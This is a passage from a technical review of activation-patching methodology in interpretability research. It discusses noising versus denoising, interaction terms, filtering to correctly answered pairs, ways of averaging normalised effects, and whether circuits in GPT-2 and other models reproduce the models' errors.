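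Miller and colleagues use a tiny transformer to explain the disagreement. It is compiled from a known program that computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing that connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems irrelevant. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information and breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task. The same question arises in GPT-2, where replacing an activation with its average over similar prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, while setting it to zero may remove that information.

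Later work has also found that scores can depend on the choice of replacement activations, but not in every case. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections and scored the resulting circuits using activations from corrupted prompts. When average activations were used instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The choice made no difference in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studied models that had learned from examples in the prompt to add 1 to every sum. Disabling the relevant heads with zeros, averages or matched activations always cut accuracy on that task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%.

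*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small under four replacement rules to find the backup heads. It scored each ranking by how well it separated backup heads from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the rule. A conditional ranking, designed to expose heads that compensate for others, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four. Some of the sensitivity to the replacement rule may therefore come from measuring components one at a time.

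### The two directions in numbers

The AND and OR circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda show why patching one component at a time isn't enough. In the table below, only components A and B respond to the difference between the prompts. The numbers are invented logit differences, with a total effect of 4 in every row. The last column shows the drop from the clean logit difference when only A is set to its corrupted value.

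| Circuit | Both corrupted | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both clean | Rise from denoising A | Fall from noising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | -2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | -2 | -2 | -2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| OR | -2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Partial AND | -2 | -1 | -1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Denoising measures what A contributes when B is corrupted, and noising measures the same contribution when B is clean. The two measurements agree only in the additive circuit.

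Noising and denoising can also disagree when components form a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean output already reflects both words. Denoising can therefore show where information is combined without identifying the components that brought it there.

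### Interactions inside a patching effect

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the gap between the two directions into a quantity that researchers can measure. They call it the interaction, and it needs four runs:

$$\text{interaction} = LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{noised}} - LD_{\text{denoised}} + LD_{\text{corrupted}}$$

For the partial AND circuit, the interaction is 2 - (-1) - (-1) + (-2) = 2. Noising A lowers the logit difference by 3, which is the denoising effect of 1 plus the interaction of 2. The same holds for B. The two denoising effects therefore add up to 2 and the two noising effects to 6, while the total effect is 4. Both sums are correct, but it would be a mistake to treat the effects in either one as separate contributions.

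Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because it excludes the interaction. The word could be misleading, since the effect also depends on the state of everything else, which is corrupted in denoising.

They measured both directions for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. A positive number means the clean activation favours the right name.

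| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 | 0.294 | -2.281 |
| 9.6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 | -0.473 | -1.558 |
| 8.6 | Steers away from the repeated name | -0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Head 8.6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising, because its signal is useful only if later heads can choose between Mary and John, and neither name is in the corrupted prompt. The effect of head 9.6 has opposite signs under the two methods.

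Interactions also affect groups of heads. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit favour the correct name when the circuit is intact and the wrong name when it is disabled.

The size of the interaction depends on the pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the product of three quantities: how much changing the prompt changes the component's output, how much it changes the information that bypasses the component, and how sharply the model's response curves between the runs. Closely matched prompts keep the first two small. When only a noun changed between singular and plural, the two directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.919 when the names swapped places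 and 0.509 with three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

That is an argument for minimal pairs, but they can also miss heads that other pairs detect. Under noising, head 5.5 ranked second with unrelated names but fell outside the top 26 with swapped names. Zhang and Nanda did detect 5.5 after changing only the last name. The difference may arise because swapping the names throughout leaves the repeated name in the same position, so a head that signals this position would transmit the same information for both prompts.

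### Reporting several designs side by side

Vaidvanathan and colleagues' 95% interval for head 9.9 runs from 2.50 to 2.65 for denoising and from 0.26 to 0.33 for noising. Each interval describes how much the average would vary across new samples of 1,000 pairs patched in the same way. The two averages differ by 2.28, about 30 times the half-width of the wider interval. More pairs would narrow both intervals but wouldn't close the gap. An interval for one design therefore doesn't include the uncertainty about which design to use.

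Averaging results across designs wouldn't help. The midpoint for head 9.9, 1.43, measures neither the effect of restoring the name nor the effect of removing it. The designs are also only the ones researchers have thought of, with no population to sample from. A range across designs is informative when researchers use them to answer the same question, as with two sets of neutral replacement words. Otherwise it is better to report the results separately and state what each one measures.

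Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a table with one row for each patching experiment and one column for each metric. Extra metrics take little extra compute because they use the same runs. For the invented head, the denoising row would show a mean effect of 0.19 in logit difference, 7% of the mean total effect, a gain of 1.7 percentage points in probability if only two answers were possible, and no change in which answer comes first. A reader who saw only the last result would conclude that the head does nothing. A second row could give the noising results for the same ten pairs, and a third the results with a different corrupted prompt.

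The components should stay fixed across the rows, because a new search under each design would change both the components and the design. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this in its "operator audit", which measures the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions. A smaller version is to repeat the main experiments once with another replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for its main results and repeats them with averages over corrupted prompts.

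Comparing two rows requires an interval for the difference between them. An effect can be statistically significant in one design and not in another when the two estimates are close together on either side of the threshold, so a difference in significance doesn't show that the designs disagree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes such a case in a test of verb agreement. In direct comparisons between replacement values, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, although that doesn't establish that the designs agree.

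When noising and denoising use the same pairs, the researcher can subtract one effect from the other within each pair and average the results. For head 9.9, this average difference, called the interaction, is -2.281 with a 95% margin of 0.066, so the two designs clearly disagree.

Choosing the main design before seeing any results also helps. Two ways of corrupting the prompt, two directions and three metrics give twelve combinations, and a researcher who chooses among them afterwards can easily end up picking the one with the largest effect.

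## What keeping only correct cases does to an average

Before patching, many researchers run the model on every pair and discard the pairs it gets wrong. This changes the population that the average describes, even though it can look like routine data cleaning. In the invented table, filtering can raise the mean effect by more than half.

### The rules in use

A one-sided filter requires a correct answer only on the clean prompt. Meng and colleagues used one for causal tracing, where the filter can't also apply to the noised prompt because that prompt has no correct answer of its own. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, defines a clean prompt as one on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, so the filter is part of the definition.

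A two-sided filter also requires the correct answer on the corrupted prompt. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used one to study how information from an image reaches a model's answer. For photographs, they took questions whose answer was "left" or "right", flipped the image horizontally and swapped the answer. They kept a pair only if the model answered correctly for both images. They reasoned that both images then contain a usable signal, and the model's errors can't confound the comparison.

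The filter removed few pairs from their main experiments. For the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-4B, the published counts imply that 959 of 990 pairs (97%) passed on questions about where one object was relative to another, and 1,770 of 1,908 (93%) passed on questions about where a single object was in the image.

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models an unfinished line of Python, such as "print(str(454", and tested whether the next token closed the right number of parentheses, from one to four. To reduce noise in the effects, they kept a clean prompt only if the model predicted the right token. They made each corrupted prompt by adding an opening parenthesis, and kept it only if the model gave the corrupted prompt's answer a higher logit than the clean prompt's answer. For some combinations of model and task, no corrupted prompt passed, so they relaxed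 this second requirement there, and their results mix stricter and looser filters.

When a model got no cases right, Rai and colleagues held that patching couldn't be applied and did not look for a circuit. For example, all four sizes of GPT-2 scored 0% when the line needed four closing parentheses.

Other studies seem to use no filter. Zhang and Nanda averaged over all 145 of their factual pairs, although GPT-2 XL scored only 49% on them. A two-sided filter would probably have removed more than half. Filtering hardly matters for indirect object identification, because GPT-2 small favours the right name 99.3% of the time and a two-sided filter could therefore drop at most about 1.4% of the pairs.

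The effect of filtering also depends on how "correct" is defined. In the invented table, an answer is correct if its logit is higher than that of the other answer. A stricter rule would require it to have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B whether a coloured shape was at the top, bottom, left or right of an image. The model was always right when they compared only those four words, so the looser rule would keep all 400 images. But over the whole vocabulary, its first choice was "center" for 184 of them, which the stricter rule would drop.

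### The case for filtering

A study of how a model recalls the location of the Eiffel Tower requires prompts on which the model does recall it. If the clean run doesn't favour "Paris", its activations may contain no trace of the fact. In that case, patching a head that normally passes the location on has no effect. Including such pairs pulls the average effect towards zero and makes an important head look weak.

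There is also a practical reason to keep only correct cases. When a model's output barely changes between the two prompts, the total effect is near zero, so the pair's normalised effect is as unreliable as pair 10's.

Both arguments are sound, but a wrong answer is only a rough sign of either problem. Pairs 7 and 8 in the invented table both have a total effect of 1.0, so the model responds equally strongly to the change of prompt. Pair 8 fails and pair 7 passes because, in pair 8, the model gives the corrupted prompt's answer the higher logit on both prompts. A pair with a clean logit difference of 4 and a corrupted one of 1 would also fail the two-sided filter, despite a total effect of 3. A threshold on the total effect is a more direct way to avoid small denominators. Requiring a total effect of at least 1.0 keeps pairs 1 to 8 and gives a mean patching effect of 0.25.

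Rai and colleagues' own results suggest that a useful mechanism can exist where a model always fails. GPT-2 XL never closed three parentheses correctly, but when the researchers amplified the outputs of five attention heads, its accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. The heads already favoured the right token, but other components outweighed them, so patching on those failures might have found a useful mechanism.

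### How the filter moves the mean

Let $p$ be the share of pairs that a filter keeps. The sum of all the effects is the sum over the kept pairs plus the sum over the dropped ones, so dividing by the number of pairs gives

$$\bar m_{\text{all}} = p\,\bar m_{\text{kept}} + (1-p)\,\bar m_{\text{dropped}}.$$

Rearranging shows how far the filter moves the average:

$$\bar m_{\text{kept}} - \bar m_{\text{all}} = (1-p)\,(\bar m_{\text{kept}} - \bar m_{\text{dropped}}).$$

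The shift is large only if the filter drops many pairs and the dropped pairs behave differently from the rest.

In the invented table, the two-sided filter keeps pairs 1 to 7, whose mean effect is 0.30, and drops pairs 8, 9 and 10, whose mean effect is -0.067. The identity gives the mean over all ten pairs as 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (-0.067) = 0.19. The one-sided filter also keeps pair 9, where the model is right on the clean prompt and wrong on the corrupted one. Its effect is zero, so the mean falls to 0.26.

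Each of these numbers is correct. The head adds 0.19 on average over pairs of this kind, and 0.30 over the pairs where the model succeeds on both prompts. A researcher may prefer 0.30 when explaining how the model solves the task, but needs 0.19 to predict the head's effect on the next pair from the same source.

Pair 9 also shows a drawback of one-sided filters when each prompt serves in both roles. The pair passes as it stands but fails when the roles are reversed, because the model gets the new clean prompt wrong. The filter therefore undoes some of the balance that using both roles was meant to create. A two-sided filter avoids this because it keeps both versions or neither.

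If a result has a fixed range, the identity limits how much filtering could have changed it, even if nobody measured the dropped pairs. In one experiment, Salazar and colleagues replaced the activations of the question's tokens in every layer with those from the flipped image, and recorded whether the answer followed the patched text or the original image. For single objects in photographs, it followed the text in 89.9% of the 1,770 kept pairs. The figure for all pairs would be 83% if the answer followed the text in none of the 138 dropped pairs and 91% if it did in all of them, so the text dominates either way.

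### Two ways to average a normalised effect

The size of a filter's effect also depends on how the researcher combines the pairs. With $E_i$ for the patching effect of pair $i$ and $T_i$ for its total effect, the two possible averages of the normalised effect are

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{E_i}{T_i}, \qquad \text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

| Filter | Pairs kept | Mean patching effect | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |
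|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.19 | -0.015 | 0.066 |
| One-sided | 8 | 0.26 | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| Two-sided | 7 | 0.30 | 0.065 | 0.078 |

Filtering changes the sign of the mean of ratios, while the ratio of means moves only from 0.066 to 0.078. The ratio of means is itself an average of the normalised effects, in which each pair counts in proportion to its total effect:

$$\frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i T_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{E_i}{T_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}.$$

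Pair 10 has a weight of 10% in the mean of ratios but only 0.7% (0.2 out of 28.7) in the ratio of means. The three pairs that fail the two-sided filter account for 6% of the total effect, so removing them changes the ratio of means little. A researcher who filters only to avoid tiny denominators can use the ratio of means instead and keep every pair.

Miller and colleagues' extreme scores on single prompts show the same problem on a larger scale. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces such extremes to the metric. A circuit's score on a single prompt tends to be worst where the full model's total effect is small, so a very poor score there doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit is defective.

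Even the ratio of means fails when the mean total effect is close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports such a case for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a version of a task with two coloured boxes. The full model scored almost the same as an empty circuit, so the denominator was close to zero. Resampling the test prompts could then change a circuit's faithfulness by roughly 122 percentage points, compared with a median of 5.6 points across versions of the tasks. Dropping a few pairs does not fix this problem when the model barely responds to the contrast across the dataset.

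A single ratio also does not show how much pairs differ. Miller and colleagues tested the circuit for indirect object identification and found that results for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

Some researchers clip normalised values to deal with small denominators. Salazar and colleagues set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because a tiny difference between the two unpatched probabilities can push a value outside that range. In the invented table, clipping would set pairs 8 and 10 to zero and raise the mean of ratios from -0.015 to 0.046. This reduces pair 10's influence but biases the average upwards, because all the out-of-range values here are negative. Clipping would also make a head that reliably worked against the clean answer appear to have no effect.

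With other metrics, filtering can make small denominators more common. Rai and colleagues scored each head by relative changes in probability, and one term of the score divides by the probability that the clean run assigns to the corrupted prompt's answer. The filter keeps cases where the model is right, and when it is confidently right, this probability is very small. A patch that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003 contributes as much as one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.3.

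### How many guesses pass

Filtering to correct cases also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers for 40 of 100 pairs and guesses between the two answers on the other 60, independently for each prompt. Of those 60 pairs, it should get the clean prompt right in 30 and both prompts right in 15. The one-sided filter therefore keeps 70 pairs, of which 43% are guesses, and the two-sided filter keeps 55, of which 27% are guesses.

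More generally, if the model knows a share $k$ of the pairs and a guess succeeds with probability $c$, a filter on $m$ prompts gives

$$\text{share of guesses among kept pairs} = \frac{(1-k)\,c^m}{k + (1-k)\,c^m}.$$

With four answer options instead of two, the share of guesses among the kept pairs falls from 43% to 27% after a one-sided filter and from 27% to 9% after a two-sided one. Both shares also fall as the model improves. If a model reliably answered 80% of the pairs correctly and guessed between two answers on the rest, guesses would make up 11% of the kept pairs after a one-sided filter and 6% after a two-sided one.

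Filtering to correct cases keeps some pairs that the model got right by chance, and these dilute the average effect. Suppose that patching a head has an effect of 0.5 on pairs the model can solve and none on pairs where it answers at random. The mean effect is 0.20 over all pairs, 0.29 after the one-sided filter and 0.36 after the two-sided filter. Even the two-sided average is 27% below the effect of 0.5 on pairs the model can solve.

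The calculation assumes that guesses are independent, which may not be true of real ones. A model that answers "Paris" to every question about a landmark gets exactly one prompt right in each pair that contrasts Paris with another city, so all of these pairs fail the two-sided filter. If each prompt serves in both roles, half of the cases pass the one-sided filter. To the extent that a model's guesses reflect fixed preferences like this, a two-sided filter removes more of them than the formula predicts.

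A model can also get both prompts in a pair right by using a shortcut. If the names appear as Mary, John, John in one prompt and John, Mary, Mary in the other, the right answer is the first name both times, so a model that always repeats the first name would pass every pair. Filtering on correctness can't remove these cases, which is one more reason to vary the order of the names so that the right answer is not always first.

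### Comparing models on their own correct cases

Researchers often repeat a patching experiment on several models and keep, for each model, only the pairs it answers correctly. The averages then differ both because the models' mechanisms differ and because each average covers a different set of pairs.

In a hypothetical second model, the head has the same effect on each of the ten pairs as in the original, but the model answers only pairs 1 to 4 correctly. The second model's filtered mean is 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the original. This difference comes only from which pairs the filter keeps, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the head matters more in the second model.

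Write $K_A$ and $K_B$ for the pairs that models A and B answer correctly, and $\bar m_A(K_B)$ for A's mean effect over B's pairs. The difference between the filtered means splits into two parts:

$$\bar m_B(K_B) - \bar m_A(K_A) = \underbrace{\bar m_B(K_B) - \bar m_A(K_B)}_{\text{change of mechanism}} + \underbrace{\bar m_A(K_B) - \bar m_A(K_A)}_{\text{change of pairs}}$$

In the example, the change of mechanism is 0 and the change of pairs is 0.15. Computing these two values may require patching model A on pairs it gets wrong, which is another reason to keep those pairs.

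Salazar and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL at three sizes (4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), each on the pairs it answered correctly. In a task with synthetic shapes, all 200 pairs passed this filter for all three models. The answer followed the image rather than the patched text in 2.0% of cases for the 4-billion model, 20.5% for the 8-billion model and 0% for the 32-billion model. The filter did not cause those differences, because all three models were tested on the same pairs.

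For photographs of two objects, the 4-billion-parameter model kept 959 pairs and its answer followed the image in 8.6% of them. The 8-billion-parameter model kept 964, and its answer followed the image in 1.3%. There were about 990 pairs in total, so both models must have kept at least 933 of the same ones. On those shared pairs, the rate would be at least 6.0% for the smaller model, even if its answer followed the image in every pair that only it kept. The rate for the larger model would be at most 1.4%, even if its answer followed the image in none of the pairs that only it kept. The gap is therefore mostly due to a difference between the models rather than to which pairs each one kept.

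Few comparisons are this secure, because weaker models fail more often and on different pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model in the same study, was right on 81.7% of the images in one set of two-object photographs. That accuracy alone doesn't determine the share of pairs kept, which could be anywhere from 63%, if each error fell in a different pair, to 82%, if the model always got both images in a pair wrong together.

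Using only the pairs that every model answers correctly means that the models are compared on the same pairs, so the researcher can subtract one model's effect from another's within each pair. However, the average then covers a narrower population, because the shared set shrinks with each added model and is weighted towards pairs that are easy even for the weakest model. Patching every model on all the pairs avoids this, although the average then includes cases where some models fail.

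Equal sample sizes don't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues replaced rejected clean prompts with new ones until the datasets were the same size. On the task requiring three closing parentheses, GPT-2 small was right 49% of the time and CodeLlama-7B 98%. The prompts for that task differ only in a three-digit number, so the number must determine whether GPT-2 small succeeds. Its dataset therefore covers about half of the possible numbers, while CodeLlama's covers nearly all.

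### Filtering after the patch

Under all the rules so far, whether a pair passes depends on the prompts and the unpatched model, so a researcher could describe the population of kept pairs in advance and sample from it again. This is no longer true when the filter uses the output of an altered model, because the intervention under study then affects which pairs are kept.

The clearest case is keeping only the pairs where the patch worked. In the invented table, the patch raises the logit difference in pairs 1 to 6, and their mean effect is 0.35. That mean has to be positive, because the filter keeps only positive effects. If patching a head raised the logit difference by 0.1 in half of the pairs and lowered it by 0.1 in the other half, the true mean would be zero, but the mean of the kept pairs would be 0.1.

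Discarding patched runs with nonsensical answers has a similar flaw. If patching a head makes the output nonsensical for half of the prompts, the average describes only the other half. The kept pairs would also differ from one head to the next, so a ranking would compare heads on different sets of pairs. Salazar and colleagues handle such outputs better by reporting, for each patch, the share of answers that match the original image, the share that match the changed image, and the share that match neither.

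The same objection applies to tests of circuits. A test that keeps only the prompts a circuit answers correctly on its own excludes many of the circuit's failures from the measurement of how well it matches the full model.

### Reporting both averages

Patching the dropped pairs usually takes little extra compute, because the filter already requires the unpatched model's answers and only the patched run is added. The logit difference is defined whether or not the model is right. For the invented head, it would be enough to report in one sentence that the mean effect was 0.19 over all ten pairs and 0.30 over the seven (70%) that the model answered correctly on both prompts. A reader could work out from those figures that the dropped pairs averaged about -0.07, but could not do so from the 0.30 and the 70% alone.

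A researcher who generates prompts until the model answers enough of them correctly may not have saved the rejected ones. They can still calculate the share kept from the number rejected, and could estimate the average effect for the rejected prompts by patching a random sample of new failures.

Some studies report results separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this for four circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with their averages, the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. One test set contained 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so an average over all its prompts would barely show the difference.

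## Experiments that compare correct answers, guesses and errors

Researchers who filter to correct cases usually assume that a model uses the mechanism under study when it answers correctly and doesn't use it when it answers incorrectly. Some experiments test the first assumption by sorting a model's correct answers by how it probably reached them. Others test the second by checking whether a circuit that explains the model's correct answers also explains its errors.

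### The 1,209 known facts

Meng and colleagues located factual recall in GPT-2 XL using only statements that the model completes correctly. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues searched the 1,209 statements in that set for answers the model could have reached without knowing the fact. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy", which the name alone would suggest.

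They tested for two such shortcuts, which they call heuristics. For the name test, they asked the model in which country or city the name is common, and flagged the original answer if it was among the ten most likely next tokens. For the prompt test, they replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and applied the same top-ten rule. The tests flagged 510 statements: 335 for the prompt, 155 for the name and 20 for both.

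They also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model could have memorised each fact, treating a score below 1,000 as a sign that it probably hadn't. About 365 statements had such obscure subjects. The two groups overlap:

| Subject's page-view score | Flagged for a heuristic | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

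The remaining 28 statements presumably had no page-view score. Only 478 of the 1,209, or 40%, had a well-known subject and no flag.

The true number of recalled facts could be higher or lower than 478. It could be higher because the top-ten rule is generous and a flag shows only that a heuristic was available. A model may know Angeli's nationality even though his name gives it away. The number could be lower if the 478 include lucky guesses, which Saynova and colleagues couldn't detect because this set has only one wording of each fact.

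The prompt flags do seem to identify statements whose answers depend less on the subject. If an answer depends on the subject, adding noise to the subject should remove most of the answer's probability. The noise removed a smaller share of the probability for statements with a prompt flag, with a rank correlation of -0.41 across the set. For 22 statements, the noise raised the probability of the answer, and 18 of those had a prompt flag. Eight other statements contain the word "not" and show how loosely a filter can define "correct". For example, GPT-2 XL completed "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of" with "medicine", which passed the filter even though it made the sentence false.

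### Separating recall from guesses and heuristics

To study these cases separately, Saynova and colleagues built new datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They worded each fact in several ways, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it was in the top three for only one. The examples below are from GPT-2 XL.

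| Kind of completion | Subject | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real and well known | Correct, confident and not flagged for a heuristic | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" Singapore |
| Heuristics | Invented | Confident and flagged for one type of heuristic | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" Japan |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure | A place or other valid type of answer, for one wording only | "Joseph Clay was originally from" Ohio |
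| Generic text | Subject of a Wikipedia article | The article's next word isn't a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" the |

Invented subjects rule out memory, because the model can't have learned facts about people who don't exist.

Only the exact-recall set requires correct answers. The guesses include wrong ones (Joseph Clay came from Philadelphia), and invented people have no true nationality. Because the datasets differ in correctness as well as in how the model reaches its answer, comparing them doesn't isolate the differences between kinds of correct answer.

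### Causal tracing on each kind of completion

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts of each kind. They normalised each effect so that confident answers wouldn't dominate the average. In a second experiment, they blocked the last token's attention to the subject, nine layers at a time. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

| Kind of completion | Where restoring a clean state helped most | Largest fall in probability after blocking attention to the subject |
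|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token | 80% |
| Heuristics | No single position | Little or none |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the prompt's last token | 40% |
| Generic text | Late layers at the prompt's last token | 7% |

The peak that Meng and colleagues had interpreted as the site of factual memory appeared clearly only in cases of exact recall. This supports their interpretation, since those are the cases where the model most likely used memory. The tracing results for both Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

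The researchers then mixed 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average over the mixture again peaked in the middle-layer MLPs, although two-thirds of the cases came from datasets that don't show this peak clearly on their own. A peak in an average over correct answers therefore doesn't establish that the model recalled most of those answers from memory. Saynova and colleagues claim only that such a mixture could produce the original result.

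Some of the contrast between recall and guesswork could reflect the model's confidence rather than how it produced the answer. The main results come from the prompts where the model assigned the highest probabilities to its answers. When the answer's probability was low, states at the last token had larger effects.

The differences are also visible in individual cases. A small neural network given only the tracing effects for one prompt identified the kind of completion 73% of the time for GPT-2 XL, compared with 25% by chance. Its most common error was mistaking exact recall for heuristics, which it did in 52 of 250 cases.

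### Evidence from newer models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, so these results are now useful mainly for reinterpreting an influential early finding. Later studies have tested parts of it on newer models, but without the same four-way split.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLPs had the largest effects. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, early attention layers had notably large effects, and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen behaved similarly.

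A second test gave a different result. The researchers restored a state but kept one module corrupted. In Qwen, keeping the key attention layer corrupted reduced the effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the key MLP layer. They argue that information can bypass a single attention layer. Blocking five attention layers at once, however, substantially reduced a measure of factual output.

Choe and colleagues used 100 facts that the model completed correctly, but did not separate answers based on recall from answers based on heuristics. Qwen may therefore differ from the other model families partly because its correct answers contain a different mix of the two.

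Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared correct answers with two kinds of error in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One kind draws on a real association between the subject and the wrong answer, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The other kind barely depends on the subject.

To tell these apart, the researchers blocked attention from the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated. The components that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors, while the other errors showed much weaker effects.

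Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from the labelling, because they selected associated errors for their dependence on the subject. As independent evidence, they report that corrupting the subject's own activations also strongly affected these errors. But those activations can affect the answer only through attention from later tokens, so this check is only partly independent. The threshold also makes the comparison uneven, because every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does.

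Even so, the study shows why a correct answer doesn't reliably indicate which mechanism produced it. Filtering to correct cases would drop every associated error, although these errors seem to arise through much the same mechanism as recall. It would also keep any correct answer that hardly depends on the subject.

### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, it should also reproduce the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues test this by splitting the prompts according to whether the full model is right. The model's choice is whichever candidate answer has the highest logit, and the circuit's choice is defined in the same way:

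$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\text{circuit's choice} = \text{model's choice} \mid \text{model correct})$$

$$A_{\text{err}} = P(\text{circuit's choice} = \text{model's choice} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

They call these correct agreement and error agreement. Error agreement requires the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model.

On the name task (indirect object identification), GPT-2 small made 884 errors in 100,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues and circuits from three automated methods, which keep only selected connections between components. They scored every circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 correct cases. The results below use mean ablation, which replaces all activations outside the circuit with average values.

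| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two candidate names, a circuit that chose at random would agree with the full model on about half of the model's errors. All four circuits agreed less often than that, because they gave the correct name on 58% to 89% of the prompts that the model got wrong. The automated methods searched for circuits whose output probabilities matched the full model's, not for circuits that gave correct answers.

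### Restoring heads to recover the errors

Zhang and colleagues next looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. They searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position for additions that raised error agreement, with a penalty for lowering correct agreement, and selected 63.

The researchers then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 held-out prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the errors and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on the correct answers. It matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, so its overall agreement hardly changed. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point loss they had allowed during the search.

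A larger circuit contains more of the model, so any additions were likely to bring some improvement. Random additions with a similar structure gave error agreement between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%, so the choice of heads accounts for much of the gain, but not all of it. Adding a constant in favour of the wrong name to the original circuit's output gave only 20.4% error agreement at the same level of correct agreement.

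They used patching to study how the added heads produced the 137 newly matched errors. One source was the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "Courtney gave a bone to", which can affect how strongly the model avoids repeating "Courtney". When they replaced the information these heads took from the object with information from a prompt about a "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. A study restricted to correct cases would have excluded all of these prompts.

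### Errors near the decision boundary

The main rival explanation for lower agreement on errors is that errors tend to have small logit margins. If the wrong name's logit is only 0.2 higher than the correct name's, a small discrepancy between circuit and model is enough to reverse the answer. Correct answers usually have larger margins, so the same discrepancy may not change them. Even a good circuit could therefore agree with the model less often on errors than on correct answers.

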